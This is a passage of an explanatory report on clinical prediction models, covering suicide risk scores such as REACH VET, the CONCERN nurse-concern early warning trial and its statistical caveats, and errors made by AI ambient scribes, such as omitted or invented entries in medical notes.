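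Few hospitals could train such a network today. According to the slides on the study, every hospital's archive has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find. The study was possible only because researchers had asked thousands of people the same questions year after year.

### Suicide risk scores from health records

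Half of the people who die by suicide in the United States received a mental health diagnosis or treatment in the year before, so their records might help to identify those in danger. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) built models to predict suicide attempts and deaths in the 90 days after a visit. They used data from almost 20 million visits by 2.96 million patients at seven US health systems. The models were penalised logistic regressions, like the first Epic sepsis model. Their 313 possible features came from up to five years of records and included diagnoses, drugs, earlier suicide attempts and emergency visits. They also included answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form whose last question asks how often the patient has had thoughts of death or self-harm.

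For visits to mental health clinics, the AUROC was 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths. For primary care visits by people with a mental health diagnosis, it was 0.85 for attempts and 0.83 for deaths. The researchers split the data by visit, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have made the test somewhat easy.

The labels may also have made the models look more accurate than they were. Bentley, Madsen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* that a diagnosis code for a suicide attempt may refer to an earlier attempt. If a patient attempts suicide in March and a clinic enters the code again in May for the same attempt, a model with the March attempt in its data will appear to predict a new one. An earlier attempt was among the strongest predictors in the study by Simon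 and colleagues, but it is unclear how much this problem affected their results.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a similar model since 2017 in a programme called REACH VET. Every month the model uses 61 features from the record to estimate each patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. The programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk, about 6,000 people. Coordinators contact these patients' clinicians, who review the patients' treatment and get in touch with them. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reconstructed the risk scores for about 6.3 million patients in each of five months of 2018.

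The table compares the two models. Its last column gives the PPV of a perfect model that flagged the same number of people or visits and included everyone who had the outcome.

| Flagged group | Outcome | Share of outcomes caught | PPV | PPV of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven health systems, top 5% of mental health visits | Attempt within 90 days | 43% | 5.4% | 13% |
| Seven health systems, top 5% of mental health visits | Death within 90 days | 48% | 0.26% | 0.5% |
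| Veterans, top 0.1% of patients | Attempt or death within 30 days | 14.5% | 5.2% | 36% |
| Veterans, top 0.1% of patients | Death within 30 days | 1.9% | 0.054% | 2.9% |

The PPV is low in large part because suicide is rare. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* reports that 0.023% of mental health visits were followed by a death by suicide within 90 days. If a model flags 5% of visits, most of its flags must be wrong, however good it is. By this standard, the model for the seven health systems did fairly well on deaths, reaching about half the highest possible PPV. Models that used the detailed timing of events did no better than simpler ones.

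The veterans' model has more room to improve. On average, 179 patients died by suicide each month, and the model had flagged only three or four of them. Flagging 5% of patients instead of 0.1% would identify more of them, but coordinators would have to follow up with more than 300,000 people a month. The programme was running in 2018, so it may have made the model look less accurate by preventing some attempts among flagged patients, though Harris and colleagues consider this effect small.

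### Did the veterans' programme save lives?

The programme could help patients even with a weak model, because a flag prompts a clinician to review their care. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) covered 173,313 people before and after the programme began. According to Harris and colleagues' summary, flagged patients completed more appointments, were more likely to have a written safety plan, and had 5% fewer recorded suicide attempts, but deaths by suicide did not fall.

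Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, re-examined deaths in a larger group over up to two years. They compared flagged patients with those just below the threshold, both before and after the programme began. Before it began, patients who would have qualified died by suicide at 1.58 times the rate of those just below. Afterwards the ratio was 1.46. The second ratio divided by the first is 0.92, which would mean an 8% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 1.24, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of almost a third to an increase of almost a quarter. The researchers estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. A randomised trial would make the groups more comparable, but it would also need a very large number of patients.

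In 2025 the department introduced a new version of the model. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version no longer uses race or ethnicity, and that it now includes military sexual trauma and partner violence, after complaints that the old one overlooked women. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 features, developed on data from more than 7 million veterans, and reports that it finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups.

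### Weaker results in some racial groups

A suicide risk model can be accurate overall but inaccurate for a small group. The Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021) describes a study, led by its researcher Yates Coley, that tested such models on about 7 million mental health visits. The models worked better for white patients than for some less common racial and ethnic groups. Coley attributes this to developers choosing the model with the best overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the largest group.

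Some groups hardly appear in the data. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* reports that American Indian patients made up only 1.1% of the visits used to validate the primary care model from Simon's research network, and that another model's validation data listed none. Small numbers also make unfairness hard to measure. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (2026) found that some models identified none of the Black patients who went on to attempt suicide, but one of its test groups had only one such patient and another had twelve.

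Suicide labels may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Officials must decide whether a drug poisoning was a suicide or an accident, and *Descriptive Epidemiology of Female Suicides by Race and Ethnicity* suggests that mistakes in these decisions may account for some of the recorded racial differences in suicide rates. If officials record suicides as accidents more often in one group, a model trained on those labels will underestimate that group's risk.

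### Clinicians, patients and the record compared

Nock, Millner and colleagues compared three sources of information on the same people in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2022). They recruited 1,818 adults who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital in psychiatric distress between 2015 and 2017. Near the end of each visit, the clinician estimated the patient's chance of attempting suicide within one month and within six months if untreated. The patient spent about 25 minutes on a tablet, answering 67 to 97 questions and taking two short reaction-time tests. A program calculated a risk score from the patient's earlier records. The researchers trained models on each source and on every combination. They identified later attempts from follow-up surveys and medical records, and estimated that 12.9% of patients attempted suicide within a month and 22.0% within six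 months.

| Source of information | AUROC, one month | AUROC, six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Record | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Record and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and record | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The clinicians did worst, even though they had met the patients and could have read the records. With standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05, the gap between the clinicians and the record could be due to chance, but the gap between the clinicians and the patients' answers at six months is too large for that. In an older Australian study that followed 7,399 patients, *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* (Tran, Luo and colleagues, 2014), a model using the patients' records also outperformed clinicians who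 had rated them with an 18-point checklist.

The clinicians' assessments added little to what the patients had reported themselves. They raised the AUROC by 0.04 at one month and 0.02 at six months when added to the record, but by only 0.01 and zero when added to the patients' answers. The clinicians may have known things that were missing from the record but learned most of them from the patients, who could report them just as well on a tablet. The patients may also have disclosed more on the tablet. Nock and colleagues cite research showing that people are often more willing to disclose sensitive matters to a computer than to a clinician.

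The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians. They had to estimate how likely patients were to attempt suicide without treatment, but many of the patients they considered most at risk then went into hospital. If treatment prevented some attempts, it made correct warnings look wrong, as with the asthmatic pneumonia patients. Nock and colleagues think this bias may be slight, because the evidence that hospital admission prevents suicide is weak. The study also excluded people who were too intoxicated, confused or psychotic to take part. These patients are the least able to fill in a questionnaire, and a clinician's observations may matter most for them.

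The questionnaire had another advantage because many of the later attempts came to light through a patient survey. Patients who are open on a tablet in the emergency department may also be more open in a survey a month later. If a patient hid both their suicidal thoughts and a later attempt, a prediction of low risk would count as correct. About 39% of patients did not complete the one-month survey, and the researchers could adjust for this only by using what they knew about those patients.

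A shorter questionnaire would probably be enough, since 20 of the questions combined with the record predicted attempts within a month as well as the full set did. The 29% of test patients with the highest scores accounted for 65% of the attempts, and the PPV was 31%. That is far higher than the 5.4% at the seven health systems, mainly because attempts were much more common among these patients. Whether 31% is high enough depends on what help follows. Nock and colleagues argue that inexpensive help, such as a safety plan or a follow-up call, would be worthwhile for everyone in this group, and that the score is more useful for rationing intensive help.

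### Why mood is hard to record

Mood can change between breakfast and lunch, whereas a blood test measures something that usually changes over hours or days and doesn't depend on the patient's willingness to reveal it. *Descriptive Epidemiology of Female Suicides by Race and Ethnicity* suggests that a person's risk of suicide may be raised for hours, days or a couple of weeks, but not for months. Its data, national counts of deaths, can't confirm this. If it is right, the veterans' programme's monthly score will often come before or after the crisis. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so it too can miss a change that began the same day.

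Patients also conceal how they feel, perhaps because they fear being kept in hospital or don't want a relative in the room to hear. Simon and colleagues report that people who say they have thoughts of death or self-harm "nearly every day" are seven times as likely to attempt suicide within 90 days as those who say "not at all". Yet about a third of attempts and deaths occur among people who answered "not at all". Some of them presumably hid their thoughts, while others may have had none when they filled in the form. More privacy might help with the first group, but someone would need to ask the second group again at the right time.

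Even an honest answer is a proxy, as spending was for medical need. The PHQ-9 question measures how often someone had such thoughts. It doesn't distinguish a fleeting thought from a plan, and two people in the same state may choose different answers, such as "several days" and "more than half the days". Clinics also used the form unevenly, so Simon and colleagues had to include a missing answer as a possible value, and interpreting that value again depends on why nobody asked.

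Recording an emotion doesn't establish what it means for the patient's risk, either. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* examined what clinicians had entered on a standard form. Veterans whose clinicians recorded suicidal thoughts were 1.6 times as likely to die by suicide within a year. But those whose clinicians recorded anger were about half as likely to die as those without it. The form didn't include what the patients were angry about. Perhaps angry patients get more attention from staff, or perhaps a patient who shows anger is still trying to get help.

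## An early warning system built on nurses' concern

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it. They may notice that a patient is paler and needs a little more oxygen, that blood pressure takes longer to recover after they turn the patient in bed, or that someone usually alert seems slightly confused. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) gives these examples and reports a trial of CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), a system that infers nurses' worry from their charting and shows it to the whole care team as a risk score. Patients whose teams could see the score had a lower risk of dying in hospital, although the way the researchers counted deaths makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

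The structured record has no field for "looks worse", but it does capture some of what a worried nurse does. The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) describes a nurse who takes a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires them only every six. Another nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60, down from its usual 90 or so. A pulse of 60 is normal, so it would not raise a score based on vital signs.

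Comments can also reveal worry. According to Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, nurses often add a comment to an oxygen reading to tell doctors that the reading is normal only because the nurses keep turning up the oxygen. The researchers add that other staff rarely read these comments.

### Does worry predict serious illness?

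Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012) studied gut feeling in Belgian primary care, following 3,369 children whom doctors had examined and judged not to be seriously ill. Six of the children later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt that something was wrong with two of those six, and with 44 children who had no serious infection. The chance of serious infection was about 1 in 23 when a doctor had this feeling, compared with about 1 in 560 overall. Still, the feeling was usually a false alarm, and doctors did not have it about four of the six children with serious infections.

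Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) found in *The fifth vital sign* that a simple score for nurses' worry on hospital wards accurately predicted deterioration within 24 hours. Entering such a score adds to nurses' paperwork, whereas CONCERN uses what they already record.

Two early studies, both summarised on Columbia University's project website, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, suggested that this could work. In one, which used data from 15,000 acute care patients and 145 who had a cardiac arrest, patients who died had 6 to 10 more vital signs recorded within 48 hours, and about one more optional comment, than those who survived. In the other, which covered 201 patients who had a cardiac arrest, those with three or more comments were more likely to die. But intensive care patients whose nurses charted vital signs more often than the required once an hour were more likely to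 survive the arrest. Extra checks may reflect the danger a patient is in or the quality of their care, so a model has to account for where and when the checks happen.

### From charting to a coloured circle

CONCERN counts how often nurses take measurements and makes little use of the values. The version described in 2021 had 15 counts, including measurements of five vital signs, comments on each of those signs, notes written, as-needed drugs given and scheduled drugs withheld. The model split each count by whether the action happened at a common or uncommon time for that action, so a temperature check at an odd hour could carry more weight than a routine one. It also searched nursing notes for 21 topics, such as pain, abnormal mental state and general concern, and used the month, weekday, hour and time since admission.

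The team trained the trial version on 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019. Like version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, it uses gradient-boosted trees. It has separate models for different situations, such as a patient five hours into an intensive care stay on a Friday night. Every hour, it processes the past 24 hours of data and estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate within the next 24. The training outcomes included death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, transfer to intensive care and calls to a rapid response team.

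Staff see the result as a green, yellow or red circle on the patient list that appears when they log in, and no alarm interrupts them. They can open a second screen to see which factors determined the score and how it has changed over up to three days. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), limits red to about 2% of patients and gives two different targets for yellow, 10% and 20–25%. The team expected yellow to be the most useful colour because staff usually already know that a red patient is in trouble.

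The researchers often say that CONCERN predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems. This figure comes from a comparison with two standard scores, MEWS and NEWS, which add up points for abnormal vital signs. For a score *x* and a time *h* hours ahead, the researchers calculated the likelihood ratio

L(*x*, *h*) = P(*x* | event in *h* hours) / P(*x* | no event in *h* hours).

A red CONCERN score had about the same ratio for an event 48 hours later as a high MEWS or NEWS score for an event 6 hours later. The 42 hours are the difference between those two times and do not mean that CONCERN flagged the same patients 42 hours earlier. Some of the events were staff decisions, such as calling a rapid response team. Nurses' worry is a common reason for those calls, so part of CONCERN's accuracy may come from predicting that a worried nurse will call for help.

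### Relaying a suspicion or copying it

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model also used staff behaviour, and doctors often already suspected what its alerts flagged. CONCERN depends on staff behaviour even more, but it passes nurses' concern on to doctors. If Mrs Doyle's nurse has been checking her every two hours, the nurse learns nothing new from a yellow circle, but a doctor who covers several wards and last saw Mrs Doyle at breakfast may learn from it that something is wrong.

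Nurses can phone the doctor, and many do. But they can find it hard to explain or justify a worry that rests on subtle signs while the vital signs are still normal, as Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*. A score also reaches colleagues the nurse would not have thought to call, but it doesn't show them what the nurse saw. The doctor can find out that there were many comments about oxygen, but has to ask the nurse or look at Mrs Doyle to learn that she has turned pale.

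A system that passes on nurses' suspicion needs a different test from one meant to detect illness before anyone has noticed it. Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's model on scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. CONCERN would fail that test by design, because it has little information to use until a nurse is worried. A fairer test would use only scores from before the doctors responded.

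That test might still find some copying. A doctor who is already worried can ask for checks every two hours, and the counts would look the same as if the nurse had chosen to do the checks. The 2021 version also searched nursing notes for topics that included diagnoses and drugs related to infection, which often reflect a doctor's decision.

### The trial

The trial, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, covered 74 units at four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. A computer randomly assigned 37 units to show the score and 37 to usual care. Each health system took part for a year, one from October 2020 and the other from October 2021. The analysis included 60,893 hospital stays.

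The table shows the number of stays in which each event came first. The hazard ratio compares the risk at any given moment on units that showed the score with that on usual-care units, adjusted for age, other illnesses, time in intensive care and several other factors.

| First event | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 |
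| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.107 |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower where staff could see the score, with a confidence interval from 22% to 47%. Sepsis was 7.5% less likely, and unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% more likely. The difference in cardiac arrests could be due to chance, and the score made no clear difference to readmissions within 30 days. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% where staff could see the score and 0.95% where they couldn't, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

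The researchers interpret the extra transfers as earlier rescues, which would fit with fewer deaths. The transfers also increase demand for intensive care, by about one transfer for every 570 stays. In *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, an enthusiastic summary of the trial, Liu advises hospitals to add intensive care capacity before they adopt such a system.

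The reported effect on length of stay contains an error. The preprint reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, but its adjusted ratio is 0.914, a reduction of 8.6%. The average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours also differ by 8.6%, or about 15 hours. Liu's summary of the journal version repeats the mismatch, giving 11.2% with a ratio of 0.91.

### Which deaths the trial counted

The five rows in each column of the table add up to the total number of stays, so each stay appears once, under its first event. The 181 and 265 deaths therefore leave out everyone who died after sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer. The score increased transfers, which can lower the death count without saving anyone, because a patient who would have died on the ward but instead dies in intensive care is counted as a transfer.

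This cannot easily explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the units that showed the score would have had about 314 first-event deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than that, so even if all the extra transferred patients had died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain. A later analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, summarised on Columbia's website, found that patients from units with the score were also less likely to die after the transfer. That is reassuring, but if the score led doctors to transfer patients who were less ill, the death rate after transfer would fall even without better care. Total deaths in each group would be more informative.

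The team also excluded patients who had do-not-resuscitate, do-not-intubate or comfort-care orders before any of the measured events. The protocol had mentioned only hospice and palliative care patients. Such an order can be a response to the score. If a doctor sees a red circle and therefore asks a dying patient about resuscitation, and the patient declines it, the stay drops out of the analysis and the death is not counted. On a usual-care unit, the same patient might have died without an order and been counted. Comparing the number of new orders in the two groups would show whether this could have affected the result.

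### Other weaknesses in the design

Patients often moved between units with and without the score. The researchers attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. For length of stay, they assigned the whole stay to the type of unit where the patient had spent more time. By chance, the usual-care group included 12 intensive care units and the score group included 9. The main length-of-stay analysis did not adjust for this difference, but a separate analysis of time to discharge did, and its results still favoured the score.

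Some changes of plan made the trial stronger. The team first intended to compare units without random assignment, but switched to randomisation before starting. They had also planned to follow whole units over time, but too many patients changed units for that analysis to work. They had meant to update the model every three months, but kept one version throughout because of an interim check at the first health system. The protocol appeared only in December 2021, after the first health system had finished, and did not list sepsis among the outcomes. The sepsis result is also the least certain of the significant ones, since the upper end of its confidence interval is 0.993.

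Staff on the units with the score also had training, posters, pocket cards and colleagues who promoted the system, so the trial tested more than the software. Some of the benefit may have come from telling doctors that nurses' concerns matter. This makes little difference to a hospital that is willing to copy the whole programme, but a hospital that only switches on the score might achieve less.

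The score also doesn't appear until a patient has been in hospital for 24 hours, so the trial cannot show any benefit for people who deteriorate on their first day. In the Tufts study of Epic's sepsis model, most cases of sepsis began within that time.

### Other hospitals and other data

Evidence from other hospitals is mostly about prediction rather than deaths. In *Conceptual framework for prediction models of patient deterioration based on nursing documentation*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) built a simpler model of the same kind with data from 208 US hospitals. Its PPV, averaged across all levels of sensitivity, was about 0.10, close to the 0.093 in an earlier study. When they trained it at some of the hospitals and tested it at the others, 94% of the test hospitals reached at least 0.10. The approach therefore seems to work at new hospitals, but most of such a model's flags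 would be false. Two leaders of the CONCERN project co-wrote the paper, so the replication was not entirely independent. The project is now studying CONCERN at five health systems, without random assignment.

In June 2026, Wan and colleagues, much the same team, reported results from combining nurses' behaviour and vital signs in a model. They used the records of 63,285 intensive care patients to predict death or cardiac arrest. The data came from between 36 and 12 hours before the event, or before discharge for patients who had neither. The F-measure in the table combines sensitivity and PPV into one number that is high only when both are high.

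| Information used | Sensitivity | PPV | F-measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and alertness (MEWS) | 24% | 12% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Frequency of nurses' checks | 23% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Using both kinds of data reduced false alerts per true alert from about seven with MEWS alone to about three. Each source evidently contains information that the other lacks. Grouping patients whose data followed similar patterns over time did not improve the predictions, and yielded an F-measure of 0.06.

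The comparison with MEWS favors the combined model, which learned its weights for the vital signs from these patients, while MEWS used fixed points and a fixed threshold. The comparison with nurses' checks alone is fairer, because both models were logistic regressions trained on the same data. The time window may also have made the task easier. Twelve hours before going home, patients probably get fewer checks because staff have already decided that they are well. A score used in the middle of a stay can't rely on that drop in checks. The study was also limited to intensive care, and its data lacked the time of day, which CONCERN uses.

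### When charting changes but patients do not

A model that infers concern from counts of nurses' actions can be misled by anything else that changes those counts. If a hospital switches from six-hourly to four-hourly checks, a routine patient goes from four sets of vital signs a day to six, and a model trained under the old policy may treat the extra two as signs of worry. This is another missingness shift, like the switch to routine lactate tests. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, warn that settings differ even between hospitals with the same record software and can change every month. Some hospitals have nurses chart only abnormal findings, while others require them to confirm every normal one. CONCERN's software checks that the volume of each kind of data matches past volumes, which should catch sudden changes like these.

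New equipment can have the same effect. *The Effect of Continuous Versus Periodic Vital Sign Monitoring on Disease Severity* found that nurses confirmed extra sets of vital signs more often after their wards introduced continuous monitoring, although patients were no less ill when they reached intensive care. Software that drafts notes could also weaken the signal in comments. An optional comment is informative because a busy nurse thought it worth writing, so if software writes one for every patient, it no longer shows that anyone was worried. The CONCERN team expects nurses to keep highlighting the readings that matter, and plans to adapt the model.

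Short staffing is more dangerous because it can make patients look safer than they are. Rossetti and colleagues describe a nurse who has just treated one patient when another's heart stops. The nurse may spend the next hour with the second patient, and the first patient's record will show nothing for that time. On a ward with too few nurses, every patient's chart may have fewer entries, and a model that treats frequent charting as a sign of danger may rate patients as low risk just when they are most at risk. CONCERN uses many hours of data, which helps with late entries but not with checks that nobody made. The trial took place during the pandemic, when staffing was poor, and the score still seemed to help.

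A lack of recorded activity is weak evidence that a patient is safe, even when staffing is adequate. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) examined pager messages that hospital staff sent about patients. In 53.8% of 5,114 deteriorations, nobody had sent a new message in the previous six hours, and in 12.6% nobody had sent one for a whole day. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge in the trial's protocol that a green circle might lead staff to overlook a patient, and they trained staff not to rely on the score alone.

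Patients whom nurses watch less closely could also get scores that are too low, a concern that the blood sugar study raised about people who speak languages other than English. In the trial, however, the score reduced the risk of death more among patients whose main language was not English, with a hazard ratio of 0.419, according to Columbia's summary of a follow-up analysis. Perhaps patients who struggle to tell a doctor that they feel worse benefit most when the doctor learns that a nurse is worried. But this is a subgroup result with the same limits on which deaths counted, and it doesn't show that the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

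## Language models that read notes and listen to visits

CONCERN has to infer a nurse's worry from how often the nurse takes a temperature. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read the nurse's notes directly. With a microphone in the room, it can also use what the doctor and patient say. Text and speech restore some of what the fixed fields leave out, including reasons, doubts and living conditions. But they do so unreliably, and anything people neither wrote down nor said is still missing.

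### What written notes add and distort

In Mrs Doyle's case, the fixed fields show a stay of four nights, and only the social worker's note explains the fourth. Doctors describe social circumstances in free text more often than they code them. A model that reads the text can pick up the problem whether someone wrote "no transport" or "daughter has gone home".

Such a model also depends on how people write notes. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, asked three physicians to describe their use of electronic records. The physicians complained that templates and copy-forward, the practice of pasting an old note into a new one, make the important sentences hard to find. One argued that billing and regulation shape notes more than clinical decisions do. Some could not tell from their own earlier notes why they had reached a decision. If the same sentence appears in ten successive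 notes, a model cannot easily tell whether a doctor checked the finding ten times or once.

Notes also differ from the visits they describe. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. More than half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts. Other discrepancies turned doubt into certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The standard was strict, since even a good short note leaves out much of the conversation. Still, a developer can't treat doctors' notes as a complete account of the visit.

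### Following a patient over time

Doctors often need several visits to understand a patient. They notice that a fever has not gone down after three days of antibiotics, or that last year's diagnosis no longer fits. Yi and colleagues surveyed 39 physicians for *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, and the physicians rated the importance of earlier visits 4.46 out of 5.

Twenty-four of these physicians had used notes drafted by AI, eight of them only rarely. AI users rated the notes 2.75 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.54 for how well they matched the doctor's own reasoning. Several physicians said the software reproduced conclusions better than the reasoning behind them. A cardiologist in training worried that a smooth summary would hide questions that were still open.

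*Beyond Prediction* classified 85 publications on AI and health records. Only 17 (20%) described a system that keeps an evolving picture of the individual patient, and 68 (80%) did not explicitly represent time. A system that doesn't represent time may take in ten years of notes and return one risk score, which doesn't show a doctor what changed or when. Few systems reasoned explicitly about absent findings, such as an expected drop in fever that didn't happen.

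The 20% figure probably makes clinical AI look worse than it is, because the 85 publications included reviews and governance papers, which have no individual patient to represent. The researchers put 50 publications in a "population-level" group that mixes such papers with some predictive systems. Of the other 35, 17 kept a picture of the patient over time.

### From a conversation to a signed note

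An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. Suppose Mrs Doyle sees her family doctor two weeks after leaving hospital. The doctor asks for her consent and starts recording on a phone, as clinicians did in the pilot in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* describes how one part of the software detects speech and separates the speakers, and a language model later turns the transcript into a structured note. In the pilot, the draft was usually ready in under a minute. The doctor then corrects and signs it.

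The length of the conversation is only a minor obstacle. Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built around the model GPT-4o, can process about 96,000 words and label each word by speaker and language, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

Information is first lost before any of this software runs, because a microphone does not pick up a wince, or Mrs Doyle's hand moving to her chest as she says "it hurts here". *Beyond human ears* points out that a human scribe in the room might notice visible distress. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), 17 family doctors around Toronto described their experience with ambient scribes, and 14 said the software left out implicit information, such as where someone was pointing.

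Much of the physical examination is silent too. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that scribes' notes were longer than doctors' notes in most sections but recorded fewer symptom variables, even after doctors had added findings by hand. This was because the doctors had not described the examination aloud in enough detail. Doctors can describe their findings aloud as they examine a patient, although one quoted in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* said this "feels a little bit awkward". It also works only for findings the doctor can put into words. A senior lung specialist told Yi and colleagues about worrying over a patient's appearance and breathing before being able to explain why.

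A transcript keeps the patient's words but usually loses how the patient said them. "I'm fine" looks the same after a long silence as after a laugh. Some of the words are also wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the scribe at a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun.

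Patients who need an interpreter face a further risk, because AI scribes can copy the interpreter's errors into the note. In simulated visits, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that one scribe carried over 11 of 20 interpreter errors and another carried over 12. The first scribe's errors included eight of the ten made in interpreting the patient's words and three of the ten made in interpreting the doctor's. The second's included all ten from the patient's words and two from the doctor's. Presumably the scribes could often rely on the doctor's original English but had only the interpreter's version of what the patient said.

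AI scribes can also change the record when they draft the note. A psychiatrist who asked a patient about hearing voices was pleased that the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations", the proper clinical term. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* warns that such a phrase can suggest a formal assessment that never took place. A good transcript doesn't guarantee a good note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated transcripts and notes separately for six products, all of which left something out. One had an excellent transcript but a less good note, and two had excellent notes but less good transcripts.

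Video can capture some of what an audio recording misses. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that received video of simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only ten of these errors were omissions. In one of the other 36, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. But most of the data points were details such as drug names, strengths and dates of birth, which are much easier to interpret than a frightened expression.

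### What three commercial scribes got wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes. The consultations were 57 British recordings with actors as patients, 45 American encounters and 40 that the researchers wrote.

An AI model went through every note 12 times, looking for one known type of error on each of the first 11 passes and for anything else on the last. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each important one, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3% of the total). Several findings can describe the same mistake, so the number of distinct errors is probably closer to 265. The table shows the six largest groups of findings.

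| Type of failure | Findings | Consultations affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen, taken for cramps, becomes a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name is inaudible gets the name of a chemotherapy drug |
| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The note gives advice for gastroenteritis but never mentions it |
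| Invented calendar date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a particular day in August |
| Examination recorded for a remote visit | 42 | 10 | A telephone consultation has examination findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be arranged appears as performed |

In one telephone consultation, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note described a rash under "physical examination". In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead staff to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

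When the scribe fills a gap in this way, it does something like imputation, but without marking the entry as filled in. An empty allergy field at least shows the next doctor, or a model that learns from the record, that the information is missing, whereas an invented allergy looks the same as a real one.

The scribes had no patient records, which in many clinics would have supplied the name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%. The share also varied by source. It was 43.4% for the British recordings but below 20% for the consultations the researchers wrote, so the overall figure does not predict the rate in any particular clinic.

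### Why the error rates disagree

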